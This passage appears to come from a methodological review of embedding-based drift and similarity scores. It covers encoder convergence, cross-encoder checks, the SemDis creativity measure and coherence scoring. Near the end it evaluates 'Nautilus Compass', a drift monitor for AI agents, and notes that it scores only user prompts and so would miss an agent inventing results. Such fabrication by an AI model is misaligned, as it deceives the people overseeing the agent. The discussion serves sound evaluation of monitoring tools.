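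So the Gaussian proof does not apply directly to encoders trained on pairs, but the argument about the parts of a cosine still applies whenever the training pairs share an attribute that the score is supposed to ignore.

### Whether encoders converge on a shared geometry

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. If this is true of text encoders, the choice of encoder might matter less over time.

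The clearest evidence on text comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system trained to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text under both. Before translation, a text's embeddings from the encoders Granite and GTR had an average cosine of −0.03. After translation from Granite to GTR, the average was 0.80, and the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. This would be very hard if the two encoders didn't arrange texts in similar ways.

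The results varied more between pairs of encoders on medical records, which the translation system had not seen in training. From GTE to Stella, the system still found the correct match every time, but from GTR to E5 it did so only 1% of the time, down from 84% on the kind of text it was trained on. Two encoders can therefore look interchangeable on one kind of text and not on another, though the translation system may have caused some of the failure.

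How well encoders agree also depends on how far apart the texts are. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared the distances between the same pairs of texts under encoders from Mistral and OpenAI. The correlation between the two sets of distances was above 0.8 for close pairs and near zero for distant ones. In a collection of arguments, agreement stayed strong up to a distance of about 0.57 under the Mistral encoder, which for embeddings of length 1 is a cosine of 0.84, or a drift score of 0.16. Most distant pairs are unrelated, so there may be little real difference among them for the encoders to measure. Still, drift scores are least comparable across encoders when a conversation has moved far from its start.

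Chen and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, short distances under two contrastive encoders differ only by a constant factor. In invariance terms, the loadings would be proportional, so rescaling one encoder's scores would make small drifts comparable.

Several studies compare language models with vision models instead of comparing text encoders with each other. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the representations of more capable models still matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but the trend in overall geometry largely disappeared.

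*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between models about which items are connected extends beyond close neighbours. When the distances also had to match, with a 10% mismatch removing about 60% of a pair's credit, only 35–39% of the agreement remained. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 vision and language encoders share the directions between items even when the items' positions differ, and that each encoder also has a component of its own that doesn't match the others.

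Two studies give reasons to interpret such agreement cautiously. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) replaced every caption with a similar one and found that most of the measured agreement between vision and language models survived, although human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong. The models agreed about broad subject matter, which is too coarse for detecting a subtle change in a chatbot's behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored as more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some agreement comes from shared architecture rather than meaning.

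Balestriero and LeCun's theorem describes the strongest form of convergence. Under their assumptions, models whose training pairs reflect the same relationships in the world end up with the same embeddings except for a rotation. Any two inputs would then have the same cosine in every such model, and a score would pass every level of invariance. Tacheny found an average raw gap of 0.181, which rules this out for those six encoders. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest a weaker form of convergence. The embeddings of separately trained image-text models matched well after a rotation, but they matched best once the researchers had subtracted each model's average embedding, which removes the shared part that raises the baseline.

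If encoders agree about neighbours but not distances, configural invariance is more plausible, but metric and scalar invariance don't follow. Configural invariance would still need its own test, because none of these studies fits a factor model to indicators such as a character's answers about its emotions and motivations. As the medical records show, agreement on encyclopedia text or image captions may not extend to such answers. Encoders could also agree because they all respond to an irrelevant feature, such as comment length, which affected all three encoders in Liu and Shu's study.

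A lack of convergence between encoders would not rule out configural invariance either. Two encoders can arrange most texts differently as long as each indicator rises and falls with its construct under both. Their disagreement over distant texts would then appear as larger errors for the conversations that have drifted furthest, which an alarm most needs to catch.

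## Scoring the same texts with several encoders

Checking a result with a second encoder takes little work, because researchers only need to embed the existing texts again. Several papers include such a check, usually to defend a finding first obtained with one encoder. None of those described here fits a factor model or tests for equal loadings and intercepts, but they show which kinds of results tend to hold when the encoder changes. SemDis, a scoring system from creativity research, comes closer to a proper test because it treats five sets of word vectors as indicators of one construct.

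### Ranking language models by drift

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measured how much a language model's answers change when the prompt is reworded. Their score, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the cosine distance between the answers to two wordings of the same request. They tested nine models on ten tasks and computed the score with each of three encoders: MiniLM-L6, MiniLM-L12 and MPNet.

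Average scores ran from 0.422 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.650 for GPT-Neo. The models ranked in the same order under every encoder, although the scores shifted a little. The paper concludes that PBSS captures a real property of the models rather than noise from the embeddings.

The ranking was easy to preserve because the models fell into two well-separated groups. Five averaged between 0.422 and 0.464 and the other four between 0.583 and 0.650, which leaves a gap of about 0.12. Each average is taken over 300 scores, so its standard error is under 0.01. An encoder would have to score whole families of models very differently to close the gap.

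Comparisons between similar models were more fragile. The paper tested for differences within groups of models of similar size, at a low and a high temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is). These are the p-values for three of the comparisons, where anything below 0.05 conventionally counts as a significant difference:

| Comparison | MiniLM-L6 | MiniLM-L12 | MPNet | All three combined |
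|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mid-sized models, low temperature | 0.036 | 0.00007 | 0.053 | 0.0000001 |
| Two large models, low temperature | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Two large models, high temperature | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.0005 |

At high temperature, a researcher using MiniLM-L6 would report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and MythoMax-13B differ, but one using MiniLM-L12 would not. The last column, which shows the combined test, is misleading because three scores of the same answers appear to be treated as independent evidence. For the two large models at low temperature, the difference was not significant with any single encoder but was significant in the combined test. The combined test statistic, 6.62, is close to the sum of the three separate statistics, 6.70, but its p-value is the one for a single comparison of two models.

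Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters also mapped which pairs of wordings produced unusually different answers, and the maps had a different structure under each encoder. They attribute this to differences in the encoders' training and depth. The encoders' scores agreed on which models drift most on average, but agreed less on which rewordings cause the drift.

The paper also argues that if the scores only reflected quirks of the prompts, the encoders would disagree. This doesn't follow, because every encoder scored the same answers to the same prompts, so an odd prompt would affect all the scores in much the same way. The encoders are also closely related. All are from the Sentence-BERT family, and two are versions of MiniLM with different numbers of layers.

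### Human and AI writing over time

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI writing changes over the years as people's writing does. The researchers collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles by 412 authors, each with at least five years of work. They had language models write a counterpart to each document on the same topic and with the same target length. They then averaged the embeddings of each author's texts for each year and added up the distances from one year to the next.

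With all-MiniLM-L6, 75% to 85% of the authors drifted more than their AI counterparts, depending on the language model. With E5-Large, the figure averaged about 68% over six language models, and the difference was significant for each of them. The conclusion survived, but the encoder mattered for individual authors. An average fall of about 12 percentage points means that the two encoders disagreed about who had drifted more for roughly one author in eight, at the very least. (The averages cover slightly different sets of language models.)

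The order reversed when the researchers replaced the encoder with TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rarer words more weight. With TF-IDF, only 20% to 33% of the human authors drifted more than the AI. Cao and colleagues treat this reversal as a separate finding, that language models vary their wording while their meaning stays much the same. A third measure, built from 20 features such as sentiment, readability and estimated personality traits, gave the same order as the encoders.

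If they are right, word counts and embeddings measure two different constructs, and the reversal isn't a conflict between instruments. But the researchers compressed the word counts to ten dimensions with singular value decomposition. Latent semantic analysis, which psychologists have long used to measure meaning, works in much the same way. The ten dimensions may therefore reflect broad topics as well as word choice.

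The percentages above are compatible with two possibilities, which a factor analysis could help distinguish. If authors who drift more in their embeddings also drift more in their word counts, the two measures could share a construct, and the reversal would come from unequal intercepts for human and AI texts. If the two kinds of drift are unrelated within each group, they don't belong on one factor, and the question of configural invariance doesn't arise.

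### Distances between models, split claims and research topics

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 language models and used MiniLM to compute the average semantic distance between the answers of each of the 703 possible pairs. They then tested whether their main measure, which is based on how well two models' answers compress together, predicts shared mistakes after controlling for semantic distance. It did, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 over ten benchmarks. The association stayed negative when they replaced MiniLM with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or with Qwen3-Embedding.

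This is a better check than swapping one MiniLM for another, because the encoders come from different developers. The distances correlated strongly across encoders, at 0.85 to 0.92. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, two encoders would still disagree on which of two randomly chosen pairs is further apart about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.85, and about 13% of the time at 0.92.

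The 703 distances also aren't independent, since each model appears in 37 pairs. If one model writes in a peculiar style, all 37 of its distances will be large under any encoder, which raises the correlation even if the encoders disagree on the remaining pairs. Tieman and Markou split each distance into a part that comes from the two models individually and a part specific to the pair. Measuring agreement on the second part alone would better show whether the encoders capture the same relationships.

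Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, used embeddings to grade systems that split a sentence into separate factual claims. To calculate their score, Semantic-F1, they found the highest cosine similarity between each claim a system produced and any claim in a reference list, then averaged these values. They did the same for each reference claim against the system's claims and combined the two averages. Changing the encoder raised or lowered the scores but kept the systems' rankings the same.

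The shift in level matters for another result in the paper. With the encoder BGE-large, Semantic-F1 came out 15 to 32 percentage points higher than a score based on shared words, and Tran and colleagues say that it outperformed the word-overlap score. Part of the gap is legitimate, because word overlap gives no credit for a good paraphrase. But Parupudi found that random pairs of texts average 0.308 under BGE-large, and taking the highest of several similarities raises that baseline further. Two texts that share no words score 0 on word overlap. A system that produced irrelevant claims would therefore also score much higher on Semantic-F1 than on word overlap, so the size of the gap is little evidence of which score is better.

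In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) studied drift in a research field, not in AI behaviour. They extracted 16,576 claims from the abstracts of a conference on language processing, grouped them into topics with an encoder, and calculated how each topic's share of papers changed from 2020 to 2025. They then regrouped the claims with eight other encoders and a TF-IDF-based representation. All nine preserved the direction of at least 11 of the 15 main shifts, with a median of 14. The TF-IDF-based representation preserved 12.

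Direction is a lenient criterion, since coin tossing would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time. The 15 shifts were also among the largest, and so the hardest to reverse. The researchers matched each original topic to the new group that shared the most claims with it, which makes a similar trend likely from the start, but neither of the two other matching rules they tried lowered the count for any representation. The result is probably sound, partly because the researchers used embeddings only to group claims and never interpreted the size of a cosine.

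### What a preserved ranking says about invariance

In several of these checks, the groups kept their order but their scores shifted. Unequal intercepts would produce this pattern, but so would other violations. Suppose encoder A gives three chatbots average drift scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, encoder B gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75, and encoder C gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. All three encoders rank the chatbots in the same order, as would any encoder whose scores rise with drift. B's scores are A's plus 0.15, so the two could have equal loadings. C's scores are 0.30 plus half of A's, so its loading is half as large.

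To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the gaps between groups in raw units. Standardised effect sizes divide a difference by its spread, so they stay the same when every loading is halved, as long as the errors shrink in proportion. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* reported similar effect sizes for two encoders, but the encoders' loadings could still be very different.

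Group averages also hide disagreement about individual texts. In the PBSS study, individual scores for a model typically differed from its average by about 0.1, nearly as much as the gap between the two clusters of models. Averaging 300 scores removes most of this variation, along with any disagreement between encoders that varies randomly from text to text. Both remain when an alarm checks one conversation at a time.

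In these papers, switching sentence encoders never reversed a main finding. Liu and Shu's forum result came closest to an exception, as it was significant under only one of three encoders. This record is hard to interpret, because researchers whose result vanished under a second encoder might well have rewritten or dropped the paper. In one case from creativity research, the choice of instrument determined the answer.

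### SemDis: five sets of word vectors and one factor

Psychologists often measure creativity by asking people to think of unusual uses for a common object, such as a box. Human raters then score each idea, which is slow and somewhat subjective. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, tested an automatic alternative that gives higher scores to ideas that are semantically further from the object. It calculates this distance using the drift formula, with the object as the reference point.

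SemDis uses five semantic spaces, which, unlike the encoders discussed so far, give each word a fixed vector whatever the words around it. Three come from the same method, which trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, and they share some training texts. A fourth, GloVe, comes from counts of how often words occur together in news and Wikipedia. The fifth, TASA, comes from applying latent semantic analysis to school textbooks and literature.

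The main study had 171 participants, who spent three minutes thinking of uses for a box and three thinking of uses for a rope. Four raters scored each idea from 1 to 5. Beaty and Johnson then fitted a model in which the five distance scores for the box were indicators of a box factor, those for the rope were indicators of a rope factor, and both factors reflected a general factor of semantic distance. They modelled the human ratings in the same way, with raters in place of semantic spaces, which gave a second general factor. The correlation between the two general factors shows how closely the automatic scores follow the human ones after removing variation specific to a single space, rater or object.

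Ideas often have several words, so the researchers also had to combine several vectors into one. They tried adding the vectors and multiplying them number by number, with these results:

| | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| χ² (132 degrees of freedom) | 266.6 | 185.8 |
| CFI | 0.927 | 0.970 |
| RMSEA | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| SRMR | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Correlation with human ratings | −0.37 | 0.91 |

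RMSEA and SRMR both measure misfit, so lower values are better. The model with multiplication fits well by the usual standards. Addition and multiplication led to opposite conclusions from the same participants, answers and semantic spaces. With addition, people whose ideas were more distant seemed less creative, while with multiplication the automatic scores accounted for 83% of the variance in the human ratings.

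The correlation of 0.91 is between factors, which the model treats as free of error. No single semantic space correlated above 0.57 with any single rater. Anyone who scores ideas with only one space should expect agreement closer to 0.57 than to 0.91.

The spaces agreed with each other unevenly:

| Correlation between | Box | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three related spaces | 0.69–0.84 | 0.84–0.90 |
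| GloVe and a related space | 0.56–0.80 | 0.81–0.88 |
| TASA and any other space | 0.31–0.41 | 0.59–0.66 |

TASA's scores for the box were also nearly unrelated to its own scores for the rope, with a correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 in the other four spaces. One likely reason is that TASA's scores for the box barely varied. The average distance from "box" was 0.98, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so TASA scored nearly everyone's ideas as unrelated to a box. This resembles the problem that Welzel and his co-authors described for countries whose answers cluster at the end of a rating scale.

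A second study used the same two objects with 142 participants. For "box", distances in the TASA space correlated with the three raters' creativity scores at −0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, while the best of the other spaces reached 0.35, 0.54 and 0.42 on the same answers. A researcher using only TASA would have concluded that distance is unrelated to creativity for this object. Most earlier research on semantic distance and creativity had relied on TASA.

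In SemDis, a good model fit supports something like configural invariance, meaning that the five spaces can reflect one factor for each object. SemDis doesn't test metric or scalar invariance, because it standardised every score before fitting the model. Standardising gives all the spaces the same mean and spread, which removes the differences that those tests examine.

The published correlations and standard deviations do allow a rough estimate of the missing loadings. As in the three-encoder formula from the section on applying invariance tests, a third space can reveal the ratio between two others. Taking one of the related spaces as the third, the ratio for the box is

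$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{TASA}}}{\lambda_{\text{GloVe}}}=\frac{0.36\times 0.03}{0.80\times 0.10}\approx 0.14$$

The other two related spaces give 0.17 and 0.18. These figures are approximate, because the standard deviations are rounded and GloVe may share something besides the construct with the related spaces. Even so, the same change in an idea's remoteness appears to move a GloVe score about six times as far as a TASA score, so raw scores from the two spaces would almost certainly fail a test of equal loadings.

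### Why length reversed the result

The raters preferred longer ideas, with a correlation of 0.41 between an idea's word count and its average rating. Word count correlated at −0.25 with semantic distance when the researchers added the vectors, and at 0.47 when they multiplied them. Beaty and Johnson attribute the negative result for addition to the fact that longer ideas tended to get higher ratings but lower semantic distances.

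The simple model of anisotropy from the previous section shows how addition can penalise length. Apply it to word vectors whose specific parts are unrelated to each other, with b again the squared length of the shared part. When we add n vectors, the shared parts build up while the specific parts partly cancel out. The cosine between the sum and the vector of the object is then

$$\cos=\frac{b}{\sqrt{b+(1-b)/n}}$$

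If b is 0.1, a one-word idea has a cosine of 0.10 with the object and a distance of 0.90. A five-word idea has a cosine of about 0.19 and a distance of 0.81, although none of its words is closer to the object. Liu and Shu also found that longer online comments looked more alike.

Multiplication has the opposite fault. Suppose an object has the vector (2, −1, −2) and an idea consists of two closely related words, (2, −2, −1) and (1, −2, −2). Each word has a cosine of 0.89 with the object. The sum of the two words is (3, −4, −3), which has a cosine of 0.91 with the object and a distance of 0.09. Their product is (2, 4, 2), because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. It has a cosine of −0.27 and a distance of 1.27, so the idea is far from the object even though both words are close to it. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so the product is usually roughly unrelated to the object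 instead of opposed to it, but the longer idea still gets a high score.

Beaty and Johnson count the positive link with length as an advantage, since human raters also reward elaboration. This is reasonable, because a more detailed idea is often more creative. But a score can agree with raters because it detects remote ideas or because it detects long ones, and a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show which.

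### Reanalyses and later versions

Yu, Beaty and colleagues examined this in *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, using data from three of the SemDis studies. Of the 7,097 ideas, 47% had only one word left after the researchers removed common words such as "the". Multiplication gave these one-word ideas low scores. Among ideas with more than one word left, the correlation between multiplication scores and human ratings fell to −0.04. The raters agreed with each other about as well on these longer ideas as on the full set, so unreliable ratings don't explain the drop.

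Multiplication therefore seems to agree with the raters in large part because it separates one-word ideas from longer ones. That is a serious weakness in a measure of semantic distance, even though the factor model fitted well.

Yu and colleagues propose using only the word in each idea that is furthest from the object. For the idea of using a box as a "breakdance platform", the score is the distance between "box" and "breakdance". Among ideas with several words, this score kept a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. It also did best when the researchers compared people instead of single ideas:

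| Study | Multiplication, few common words removed | Multiplication, more common words removed | Most distant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and rope, main study | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Box and rope, second study | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Brick | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The new score still rises with length, since the largest of five distances tends to exceed the largest of two. The researchers consider this desirable because the ratings also rise with length. The choice of common words to remove also affected the results. In the main study, using a list of 329 words instead of 174 raised the correlation by 0.07 with the same five spaces.

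The figure of 0.61 comes from applying the original scoring method to the original data, for which SemDis had reported 0.91. The drop isn't a failed replication, because the reanalysis calculated the correlation differently. It fitted the human and automatic sides separately and then correlated the resulting estimates for each person, and error in those estimates lowers the correlation. The researchers changed the approach because, when they tried to fit both sides in one model, as SemDis had done, some versions gave impossible results, such as correlations above 1. They suspect that the model's structure was wrong. A correlation as close to 1 as 0.91 deserves some caution when it comes from a model of this kind with only two objects.

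*Semantic Spaces Are Not Created Equal* (2023) compared several ways of weighting semantic spaces in eight samples, including plain averages, factor loadings and weights chosen for reliability. Reliability was mostly above 0.80, and the scores predicted other measures about equally well under every scheme. A team that combines encoders can probably use a plain average of standardised scores without losing much.

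*S-DAT* (2025) replaces word-vector spaces with multilingual embeddings to score creative thinking in eleven languages, and describes its results as consistent across them. Comparing scores between languages requires a distance to mean the same in Hindi as in English. Agreement between encoders couldn't establish this, because the encoders might all have been trained on less Hindi than English text.

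### What a common factor removes and what it keeps

Suppose the score from encoder k is the sum of three unrelated parts: the construct T, an error S that all encoders share, and an error U specific to encoder k.

$$y_k=T+S+U_k$$

If we average K encoders, the share of the variance that comes from the construct is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_S+\sigma^2_U/K}$$

If the construct has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each encoder's specific error 1, the construct accounts for 40% of the variance in one encoder's scores and 59% in the average of five. Adding more encoders can't raise this share above 67%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

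The usual statistics would make the five-encoder score look better than it is. A reliability coefficient counts all the variance the encoders share as true score, so it would be (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.88. A factor model would have the same problem.

In SemDis, the common factor reduced the influence of TASA, whose scores for the box had little in common with those from the other four spaces. It could not remove the effect of length, because the researchers combined words in the same way in all five spaces. When they switched from addition to multiplication in every space, the correlation with human ratings went from negative to strongly positive.

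Combining several spaces doesn't always remove the quirks of a single one either. Yu and colleagues found that multiplied scores rose and fell as ideas got longer, and traced this to certain spaces, GloVe in particular. In GloVe, the numbers at a given position tend to have the same sign for most words. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so ideas with an even number of words moved away from the object and those with an odd number moved back. With only five spaces, a quirk this strong can still affect the combined result.

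A common factor also gives more weight to what most of the spaces share. Three of the five SemDis spaces were built with the same method from overlapping texts, so whatever those three share can be mistaken for the construct. This happened in a task where participants answered with a single verb, so no vectors had to be combined. In one sample, two of the related spaces correlated with rated creativity at 0.32 and 0.35, while GloVe reached 0.61. The common factor reached 0.49, lower than GloVe, TASA and the third related space on their own. In a different word-association task, the factor did slightly better than any single space, at 0.85 against 0.82 for the best of them. Beaty and Johnson acknowledge that the overlap in training texts may have influenced their findings.

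For AI scores, researchers would therefore need to vary the steps that all the encoders share, such as splitting the text, removing words and pooling vectors, as well as choosing encoders from different families. If every encoder in a study receives the same ten-turn blocks of conversation, an error caused by the blocks will look like part of the construct.

Errors of this kind can also favour one group over another. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* used SemDis to compare 256 people with chatbots. Three AI systems used the expression "DIY" a total of 14 times, while all the people used it only twice. The researchers edited the answers before scoring because such a difference could distort the comparison. If an expression like this raises the distance in all five semantic spaces, the chatbots get a higher intercept in each, and the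 difference appears in the common factor as creativity.

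## Comparing scores with human ratings and with deliberately altered texts

To detect errors that several encoders share, such as the effect of length in SemDis, researchers can ask people to rate the same texts, or they can alter a text in a known way and check whether the score responds as it should.

### Coherence

The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described schizophrenia as involving a "loosening of associations". In 2007, Elvevåg and colleagues tried to measure this by averaging the similarity between consecutive words in patients' speech, expecting looser associations to make neighbouring words less similar. Several later studies found the opposite, that patients' consecutive words or sentences were more similar than those of healthy people, and took this as a sign of a "shrunk" semantic space. If both low and high similarity can count as a symptom, researchers need separate evidence that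 the score measures coherence.

He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, looked for that evidence. They begin with a sentence and a scrambled version of it, and give the average similarity between adjacent words under three models:

| Model | "A fox jumped over the tree" | "fox tree jumped over the a" |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.160 | 0.194 |
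| BERT | 0.465 | 0.512 |
| GPT-2 | 0.981 | 0.982 |

All three models give the nonsense version the higher score. This is less surprising for fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, than for BERT and GPT-2, whose vectors depend on the surrounding words. One sentence is weak evidence, so the researchers then used 4,800 English texts, 1,002 Danish texts from Reddit and wikis, and 500 Chinese essays. Experts had rated the coherence of each text from 1 to 3.

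The researchers computed 131 measures for each text. Many came from the similarities between neighbouring words or sentences, including their average, their spread and how they fluctuated over the text. Others compared each sentence with the average embedding, or treated the text as a network of similar words. Two measured how well a language model could predict the next word or sentence. A measure passed if its correlation with the ratings had the same sign in all three languages and was significant in each, or significant in two and nearly so in the third.

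Six measures passed. In less coherent texts, neighbouring sentences were less similar on average, their similarities had a longer tail of high values, and sentences were further from the average of what came before. The network of BERT embeddings was less clustered, and both the next sentence and the next word were harder to predict. All but one of the correlations were weaker than 0.3, a level that accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. The exception was a correlation of −0.358 between coherence and the unpredictability of words in English.

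The similarity of adjacent words did worse. With fastText, it did not correlate significantly with coherence in any language. With BERT, the correlation was positive in English, negative in Chinese, and negative but not significant in Danish.

Some of this weakness comes from the ratings. The experts who rated the English texts agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.18 and 0.39 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Random error lowers a correlation according to

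$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{score}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{rating}}}$$

He and colleagues report a reliability of 0.573 for a separate set of ratings on which experts agreed about as poorly. If the ratings of the English texts were equally reliable, and the score had no random error, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.40. The measures would still miss most of what people mean by coherence.

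The change of sign between English and Chinese looks like a failure of configural invariance, because the same indicator seems to reflect coherence in one group and a lack of coherence in the other. But each language had its own BERT model and its own kinds of text, so the cause could be the language, the encoder or the genre. Running several multilingual encoders on similar texts in each language would help separate these possible causes.

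He and colleagues also tested the six measures, plus the two word-level averages, on recordings of 94 English speakers describing pictures. Human raters found people in a first episode of psychosis clearly less coherent than healthy people. Three of the eight measures were significantly related to the ratings: the predictability of words, the skewness of sentence similarities, and the similarity of adjacent words under BERT, which had failed the test across languages. The average similarity of neighbouring sentences, the usual coherence score for chatbots, was not significantly related to the ratings. The sample may have been too small to detect a relationship, since a study of 94 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

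### Meaning and form

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt. The researchers had edited some of the answers to change their form (how an answer is written and laid out) while keeping their meaning. Three people rated each pair for overall similarity. In a second round, they rated similarity of meaning and of form separately.

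They then compared the ratings of meaning with several automatic measures:

| Measure | Correlation with rated similarity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of whole answers | 0.417 |
| Matching of individual sentences, with the same encoder | 0.606 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.538 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.525 |

Scores from embedding whole answers correlated less well with human ratings than counts of shared words and phrases did, although with 90 pairs the differences are uncertain. Sentence matching used the same encoder as whole-answer embedding, so its higher correlation comes from comparing smaller pieces of text. One pair had a cosine of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

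Cosine similarity did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form (0.140). It was also nearly unrelated to whether the two answers had similar lengths (0.075) or both used headings (−0.020). This doesn't conflict with Liu and Shu's finding that pairs of long texts look more alike than pairs of short ones, because Qiu and colleagues measured the difference in length within a pair.

Insensitivity to form is a fault for some constructs but not others. A grounding score should ignore form, because an answer can present a document's facts in any layout, but a persona drift score probably shouldn't, because a chatbot that switches from friendly paragraphs to curt lists has changed in a way users would notice. In the study, people's ratings of overall similarity still correlated with form after the researchers controlled for meaning (partial correlation 0.326), though less strongly than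 with meaning after they controlled for form (0.714).

The choice of measure also changes what we conclude about AI systems. Qiu and colleagues compared answers from 18 language models on a scale where 1 means that answers from two models are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are only as similar as randomly paired answers. Judged by embedding similarity alone, the models would seem nearly interchangeable, with a score of 0.905, but they scored only 0.341 on BLEU and 0.101 on how they end their answers.

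### Drift

AI systems that monitor the news can keep the same label on a story while its meaning changes, for example when reports of an accident become reports of sabotage. Russell (2026), in *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines*, tested whether drift scores detect such changes. Russell grouped 1,032 headlines and snippets from ten news stories into 37 one-day windows. Two people judged whether the framing had shifted since the previous window, and their disagreements were adjudicated. The final labels counted 17 windows as shifts and 20 as non-shifts.

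Russell reports the area under the curve (AUC) for each measure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen window with a shift scores higher than a randomly chosen window without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding drift combined with change in key terms | 0.909 |
| Embedding drift from the first window | 0.894 |
| Change in key terms since the previous window | 0.841 |
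| Embedding drift from the previous window | 0.797 |

The change in key terms, a measure of word overlap, did worse alone than embedding drift from the first window, but combining the two gave the best result. The improvement over embedding drift alone was tiny. Of the 340 possible pairs of a shift and a non-shift (17 × 20), the combined measure put about 309 in the right order and embedding drift put about 304.

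The AUCs may also be too high. Russell breaks down 30 of the 37 windows by type of change, and those 30 include all 17 shifts, so the other seven must have no shift. They may be the opening windows of stories, which have a drift of 0 by definition and no earlier framing to depart from. If so, 7 × 17 = 119 of embedding drift's correct pairs were automatic, and its AUC on the remaining windows would be about 0.84. That would still be a good result for such a simple score.

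The two people agreed at a kappa of 0.570. Their kappas with the adjudicated labels were 0.671 and 0.784, compared with 0.549 for the best language model, GPT-5.5. This comparison favoured the people because the adjudicated labels came from their own judgments.

Russell argues that the embedding results show that the signal isn't just a product of the method for extracting key terms. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary in general. When a story changes from an accident to an attack, the words change along with the framing, and either change could affect the embeddings. Russell also cautions that the embeddings could depend on the number of articles, the mix of sources and the choice of encoder, and the study used only one encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2.

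In *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (2026), which sets out the theory behind these measures but reports no data, Russell warns that a large drift can reflect a rotation of the whole embedding space. This can't happen while the same encoder scores every text. But if a provider updated its encoder halfway through a conversation, a word-for-word repetition of the first answer could appear to have drifted.

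*Nautilus Compass*, the drift detector that relies on examples of behaviour, reached its AUC of 0.92 on 100 synthetic prompts in four steps:

| Version of the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Abstract maxims as examples, Chinese-focused encoder | 0.506 |
| Examples rewritten as concrete actions | 0.793 |
| Comparison with the three closest examples, not the average of all | 0.794 |
| Multilingual encoder | 0.835 |
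| Ten examples added to fix errors on the test | 0.923 |

Rewriting the examples added 0.29 and changing the encoder added 0.04, but the paper reports only one change of encoder, made after the biggest improvement.

As the paper acknowledges, the final figure of 0.92 is too high because the developer wrote the last ten examples after looking at mistakes on the same 100 prompts. Its abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, with labels from a language model, but the section on that test says the results will follow later. The detector also scores the user's prompts, not the agent's answers, so the score would not change if an agent started inventing results in response to ordinary prompts.

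The original examples were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and the rewritten ones described actions in the first person. The paper attributes the improvement to grammar, since the rewritten examples were phrased more like the prompts. If so, the score is very sensitive to phrasing, which has nothing to do with drift. But the rewritten examples were also more concrete, so some of the improvement may come from their content.

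### How a confound can produce agreement with raters

A score can agree with human ratings without measuring what the raters meant to rate. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that matches human labels because both the raters and the classifier treat African American English as toxic. The correlation could be 0.7 or higher, and the classifier would still label harmless comments in that dialect as toxic.

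The raters don't have to share the bias. Suppose a drift score responds only to the length of an answer, and the chatbot in the study tends to write shorter answers as it drifts, so that length and drift correlate at 0.8 in size. Suppose also that careful raters, who ignore length, produce ratings that correlate with real drift at 0.9. If the remaining errors are unrelated, the score and the ratings will correlate at

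$$0.8\times 0.9=0.72$$

That would look like good validation, but the score would detect nothing if we then used it on a chatbot whose answers were always about the same length.

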